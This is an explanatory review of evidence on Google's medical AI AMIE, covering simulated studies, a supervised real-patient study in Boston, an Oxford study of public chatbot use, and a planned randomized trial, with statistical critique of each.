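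The study also included RxQA, a test of 600 multiple-choice questions about medicines. On the harder questions, AMIE scored 58% and physicians 48% when both could look things up. Their scores on the easier questions did not differ significantly. Gemini 1.5 Flash had drafted the questions, and a referee worried that this might favour AMIE, which runs on the same model. But the researchers kept only questions that Gemini could not answer without the drug's label, which should have made the test harder for AMIE when it had no access to the labels.

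The repeat-visit study mainly adds to the multimodal study evidence that AMIE's management plans can still be rated well when a patient returns with new information. But the patients were again actors communicating by text, and the physicians again came from only two countries. The visits were also only a day or two apart, even when the scenario set them weeks or months apart, so the physicians did not have to remember a patient for as long as they would in practice.

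### Was the comparison with physicians fair?

Julie Jacko, a professor of health informatics at the University of Edinburgh, praised the disease management study's design but called the comparison "somewhat asymmetric" in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to presentation of two new medical AI models*. The developers built AMIE to find guidelines and organise its plans around them, while doctors are free to depart from guidelines. Jacko added that many of AMIE's gains were in how precise and complete its plans were, rather than in clinical correctness.

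The first criticism is strong, especially because the guidelines were British and the physicians were not. The physicians could take as long as they wanted to consult the guidelines after each chat, but that is no substitute for years of using them. The second criticism is only partly right, because the specialists also judged AMIE's treatments appropriate much more often. But a rater may find a plan less appropriate simply because it is vague, so the two ratings are not fully independent.

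One of *Nature*'s referees, a physician, read some of the conversations and found one study physician's behaviour "highly questionable". The referee said that this physician jumped to a conclusion in a rheumatoid arthritis case without asking further questions. Another physician's consultation seemed much more normal to the referee. If weak consultations were common, AMIE's lead is weaker evidence that it would outperform good doctors. Readers cannot easily check how common they were, because the published paper includes AMIE's output for every scenario but the physicians' conversations for only two.

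The same referee tried AMIE and found it slow, saying that it asked many questions without narrowing down the diagnosis, like a medical student. This is one person's experience, but few people outside Google's studies have been able to use the system. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), Alfonso Valencia of the Barcelona Supercomputing Centre argued that independent evaluation is impossible while AMIE is closed, which limits how far anyone can trust its results. He also doubted that close adherence to guidelines is always an advantage, since real cases often call for flexibility.

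It is also unclear how much of AMIE's performance comes from the program around the model. Xing had suspected that general progress in AI mattered more, and an experiment by Liévin and colleagues partly supports this. In simulated consultations, their agent structure improved AMIE's history-taking with Gemini 1.5 Flash but gave the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash little or no benefit. The multimodal study's three-phase framework might also add less to a current model than it did to Gemini 2.0 Flash. Video may be an exception, since the extra agents in AMIE (Video) helped even with Gemini 3 models. This is probably because the Talker has to answer too quickly to do all the reasoning itself.

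Dominic Oliver, a psychiatry researcher at the University of Oxford, raised a problem common to all these studies. Actors know from their scripts which details matter, while real patients may not recognise a symptom or may struggle to describe it. Oliver has received consultancy fees from Google DeepMind for other work.

Xing also criticised the disease management study for going back to simulation after a study with real patients, in which doctors wrote more practical and cost-effective plans than AMIE. The order of publication is misleading, since the disease management study appeared as a preprint in 2025, before the results from real patients. But he is right that its high scores for management plans do not refute that finding.

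## Studies with real patients

Between April and November 2025, Brodeur and colleagues had patients at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston chat with AMIE before an appointment while a physician watched. In this study, doctors wrote more practical and cost-effective plans than AMIE. The preprint came out in March 2026, and *The Lancet* published the study in October.

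This version of AMIE used an adapted form of the multimodal study's framework but was text only, so patients could not show it a photograph, an ECG or a lab report. The Boston study therefore does not test the multimodal ability that the *Nature Medicine* paper is about.

### From the chat to the appointment

The patients had booked a prompt visit, in person or remotely, about a single complaint. Clinic staff had decided that these patients did not need emergency care. Brodeur and colleagues excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. Participants had to speak English as their main language and use the clinic's online portal. They also needed a laptop or desktop computer, because the supervision depended on screen sharing.

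Each patient went through the same steps:

1. Up to five days before the appointment, the patient typed with AMIE while sharing the screen on a video call. A physician watched with camera and microphone off.
2. AMIE took a history and then presented possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. If the patient asked, it also suggested next steps to raise there.
3. The supervising physician talked to the patient straight afterwards, answered questions and corrected any errors.
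4. The clinician due to see the patient received the transcript and a summary. These included AMIE's possible diagnoses but not its management plan, which the researchers kept for later analysis.
5. Eight weeks after the appointment, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's output read the patient's medical record and agreed on a final diagnosis.

The supervisor had to stop the chat in any of four situations:

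- The patient seemed about to harm themselves or someone else.
- The conversation with the AI was causing the patient significant distress.
- The supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm.
- The patient asked to stop.

The clinicians were a more mixed group than in the simulated studies. Of the 100 patients who completed a chat, 62 had an appointment with a fully qualified physician, 26 with a resident and 12 with a nurse practitioner. After 50 chats AMIE had become slow, so the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash.

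### Why reports give both 98 and 100 patients

| Stage | Patients |
|---|---:|
| Agreed by phone to take part | 140 |
| Signed the consent form and started a session | 114 |
| Completed the chat with AMIE | 100 |
| Completed the chat and attended the appointment | 98 |

One hundred patients completed chats, and this is the right figure to use for safety during the conversation. Two of them missed their appointment. One could not have a remote visit under state law because they were outside Massachusetts that day, and the other had recovered. Results on diagnoses and management plans require information from the appointment, so they cover only the other 98 patients.

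Of the 14 people who started but did not finish, seven had technical trouble or departed from the study's protocol, and five encountered a system failure. The other two had to leave the study because one wanted help with a pregnancy-related matter and the other with a mental health problem, rather than the complaints they had booked for.

About 7% of the 1,452 urgent visits scheduled at the clinic during the study led to a completed chat. Participants were younger than the clinic's usual patients, more than half of whom were over 60. The age difference was probably due in part to the need for a computer and some technical confidence.

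### No stops, some corrections

The supervisors did not stop any of the 100 chats for safety reasons. That is reassuring, but 100 chats are too few to rule out an uncommon problem. If a share p of all such chats would require a stop, the chance of seeing none in 100 is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when:

```
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%
```

The result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, or about 43 patients over the clinic's 1,452 urgent visits.

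The preprint lists three occasions when a supervisor spoke up without stopping the chat. In one, the supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and the patient did not have one. In another, the supervisor clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, the supervisor corrected AMIE's statement that the date of a past operation was in the future.

Two of these three remarks concerned emergencies, where an omission can do the most harm. None of the three met the criteria for a stop, so the count of zero stops leaves out cases in which a physician thought the patient needed to hear more or AMIE should have asked more.

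The journal version seems to count these events differently. According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, AMIE hallucinated in one conversation and supervisors added clinical information in five. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians made corrections or additions in up to six chats. The total would be five if the hallucination occurred in one of the chats with added information. Neither report explains why the preprint has only three.

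It later emerged that a clinician had rated one conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed a possible cancer, which made the patient anxious. Hits Radio does not mention whether the patient had cancer. If not, a doctor might have kept the possibility private until a test made it more likely.

The safety result also applies only to patients whom staff had already screened. None of them went on to emergency care, so the study could not show whether AMIE recognises a real emergency. The patients knew that a physician was watching, and Brodeur and colleagues think this may have discouraged them from testing AMIE with misleading claims found online. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the UK's Royal College of GPs, told Hits Radio that the study cannot show how safe AMIE would be without such close supervision. The researchers wrote that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous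 use for diagnosis, triage, or management".

### How often AMIE listed the final diagnosis

AMIE ranked the final diagnosis first for 55 of the 98 patients (56%), in its top three for 73 (74.5%), and in its top seven for 88 (90%). These figures include near misses, because the two physicians who scored each list from 1 to 5 counted a 4 (very close but not exact) as a match. AMIE's lists contained the exact diagnosis for 80 patients (82%).

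The final diagnosis was also not fully independent of AMIE, because the clinician could read AMIE's list before the appointment. Suppose a patient has a sore knee, AMIE suggests a mild sprain, the clinician agrees, and the knee gets better by itself. The medical record then lists a sprain and AMIE's answer counts as correct, even though the clinician may have got the diagnosis from AMIE and nobody checked it.

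No diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients. AMIE was somewhat more accurate for these patients than for the 46 whose diagnosis was confirmed by a scan, lab result or other test, although the difference was not statistically significant. The 46 confirmed cases are better evidence of AMIE's accuracy. Brodeur and colleagues report that accuracy remained high in this group, but the group is small.

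The clinicians have no comparable accuracy score, because their own conclusions often served as the correct answer. Eight physicians, in panels of three per patient, instead rated the quality of both lists without being told which was AMIE's. The researchers first cut the longer list to the length of the shorter one, which removed the advantage AMIE's long lists may have given it in the simulated studies. The panels found the two lists equally good for 67 patients, the clinician's better for 18 and AMIE's better for 13.

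### Practicality and cost

The same panels rated the management plans. The table shows for how many of the 98 patients their typical rating was favourable or very favourable:

| Quality of the plan | AMIE | Clinicians | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Practical | 92 | 98 | 0.003 |
| Cost-effective | 83 | 95 | 0.004 |
| Appropriate | 81 | 92 | 0.1 |
| Safe | 91 | 93 | 1.0 |

The clinicians' plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) calls this expected, because AMIE could not examine the patient or read the medical record. The clinicians could do both, and they also had AMIE's transcript and knew what their clinic could easily arrange. Someone who knows less about a patient has good reason to order more tests. The explanation is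 plausible, but the researchers did not test it by giving AMIE the record or by asking clinicians to write a plan from the transcript alone.

Brodeur and colleagues describe the plans as similar in overall quality, and the panels' direct comparison supports this. The panels judged the clinician's plan better for 26 patients and AMIE's better for 25, and found no difference for 47. The ratings of appropriateness are less favourable to AMIE. The researchers corrected for asking five questions by multiplying each p-value by five. If the published p-value of 0.1 includes this correction, as the 1.0 for safety suggests, the uncorrected value was about 0.02. AMIE's plans may therefore have been somewhat less appropriate, and a larger study could settle the question.

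The researchers had Gemini rewrite every plan in one style, with exactly two steps each for tests, treatment and follow-up, to hide who had written it. They then asked the raters to guess which plan was AMIE's, which the multimodal study had not done. The raters guessed in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were correct. Chance alone would give 50%, so the blinding was only partly successful. Limiting every plan to six short steps may also have hidden overlong lists of tests, making the plans that had them look better than they were.

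### No comparison group

Every patient in the study used AMIE, so there was no similar group who went to their appointment without it. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam accept that the study cannot measure AMIE's benefit over usual care. Comparing two plans for the same patient shows which one physicians prefer on paper, but not whether anyone recovered sooner, avoided an unnecessary test or got a dangerous disease diagnosed in time.

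Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits, but for 16 of those they had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary. Of the other 44, they found the material helpful for preparation in 33 and thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did in 25. The survey did not establish whether those changes were improvements. A clinician might have asked about a symptom they would otherwise have missed, or stuck too firmly to AMIE's first suggestion, a risk that the supervisors raised in interviews.

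Google announced the journal publication under a more ambitious title, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). The preprint supports this claim largely with interviews. The ten clinicians who saw the most participants said patients arrived better organised, rapport came more quickly, and less of the visit was spent collecting facts. These benefits are plausible, but they may not be due to AMIE alone, because the patients had also just talked to a supervising physician who could answer their questions and calm their worries.

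### What changes when the patients are real

Brodeur and colleagues note that real patients consistently trusted AMIE less than actors had in simulations. Fewer than half felt that it would keep their information confidential, or that it was honest and trustworthy. Actors have no medical secrets to protect, so they can easily give a generous answer about confidentiality. Most patients would still have been happy to use AMIE again, and their general attitude to AI improved after the chat and stayed higher after the appointment.

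Physicians also gave AMIE higher scores than patients did for understanding concerns, addressing them, showing empathy and protecting the patient's welfare. The specialists' high scores in the multimodal study are therefore a poor guide to how patients would have felt.

Actors follow a script that sets the topic of the consultation, but two of the Boston patients changed the subject altogether. Supervisors noticed that older patients often took a long time, because they typed slowly and had many illnesses and medicines to describe. Google Research's *SymptomAI*, a study that randomly assigned 13,917 people to one of five experimental AI interviewers, starts from the same concern, arguing that earlier tests did not capture how people with different levels of medical knowledge describe symptoms, or how much they leave out.

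AMIE ranked the right condition first for 56% of the Boston patients, compared with 90% of the actors who used text chat in the later video study. One reason may be that many everyday complaints are mild and never get a firm diagnosis. The models and cases also differed, so the gap does not measure the effect of real patients alone.

In the multimodal study, every actor had an artifact ready to share, but real patients may not. A rash may have faded or be somewhere the patient cannot photograph, and few people with chest pain have a recent ECG at home. AMIE would then have to detect that important information is missing and send the patient to someone who can obtain it.

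Mistakes also matter more with real patients. A false alarm can frighten a patient for days, as the possible cancer diagnosis may have done, and false reassurance can delay treatment.

### How members of the public fare with chatbots

The Boston patients had a physician on the call and an appointment already booked. Most people who ask a chatbot about their health have neither. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to that situation in a randomized experiment at the University of Oxford, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

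The participants were 1,298 adults in the UK, recruited between August and October 2024. Each read one or two of ten written medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and imagined being the patient. They chose among five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had influenced their choice. Physicians had agreed on the correct answers beforehand.

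Chance determined whether a participant used GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The researchers collected 600 responses for each of the four groups. They also gave the scenarios directly to the three models:

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
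|---|---:|---:|
| The models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and significantly worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. At that ratio, if a third of the chatbot users had named one, about 47% of the control group would have. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

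The models' medical knowledge was clearly not the main problem. Bean and colleagues found that information was lost both from user to chatbot and from chatbot to user. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users had not told them enough. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those 16 the user never added more symptoms.

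When a chatbot did mention the right condition, people often failed to pick it out. The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, about a third of them correct, and users had no good way to tell which ones were. The advice could also depend on small differences in wording. When two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar terms, one reply recommended emergency care and the other recommended lying down in a dark room.

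AMIE's design addresses part of this. It asks for missing information before it suggests a diagnosis, while the chatbots in the Oxford study mostly responded to whatever the user typed. AMIE also ranks its suggestions. But a patient still has to understand the list and act on it, and in Boston a physician was there to help.

The Oxford study also has limits. The participants were not ill, so they had less reason to persist, and a person reading a description of a headache may overlook details that someone in pain would mention. The models date from 2024, and current ones are much stronger. Better models should give fewer inconsistent answers, but they may not help when the user leaves out the crucial symptom.

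Some evidence points the other way. Cheng (2026), writing for the website *2 Minute Medicine*, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues of people who used an AI platform to assess their own symptoms. The participants became less uncertain and used healthcare more appropriately. The effect of medical AI on the public probably depends a good deal on how the tool questions people and presents its advice, so neither study is enough to predict how AMIE would do.

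Bean and colleagues repeated the Oxford experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the human participants did. Their scores on this task were also unrelated to real users' scores in the same scenarios, so the simulation could not be used to predict which cases people would find difficult. This is relevant to AMIE because the automated tests that guided its design also relied on simulated patients, although in those tests AMIE made the diagnosis and the patient only had to answer questions.

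### The trial with Included Health

A randomized trial could supply the comparison group that the Boston study lacked. In *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced one on 3 February with Included Health, a US provider of remote care. The trial tests how well Google's conversational AI manages interactions with real patients in virtual care, compared with standard clinical practice. Researchers randomly assign consenting participants from across the US to one kind of care or the other.

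In the announcement, Schaekermann and Chen say they want to learn about the system's helpfulness and safety and about the experience of patients and clinicians, but they do not name a main outcome or a number of participants. They describe a system that draws on several Google projects, including AMIE, but do not specify whether patients will be able to send images, so the trial may not answer the multimodal question either.

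At the time of the announcement, the trial still needed approval from an ethics board. By June, Google had launched it, and in August Palepu and Schaekermann called it ongoing. Google has not reported any results.

The choice of outcome will determine how much the trial can establish. A few hundred patients would be enough to detect a large difference in satisfaction or in the time a clinician spends on each visit. Serious harm is much rarer. Suppose it affected 1% of patients with standard care and 2% with the AI system. To have an 80% chance of detecting that doubling at the usual 5% significance level, the trial would need about:

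```
(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300 patients per group
```
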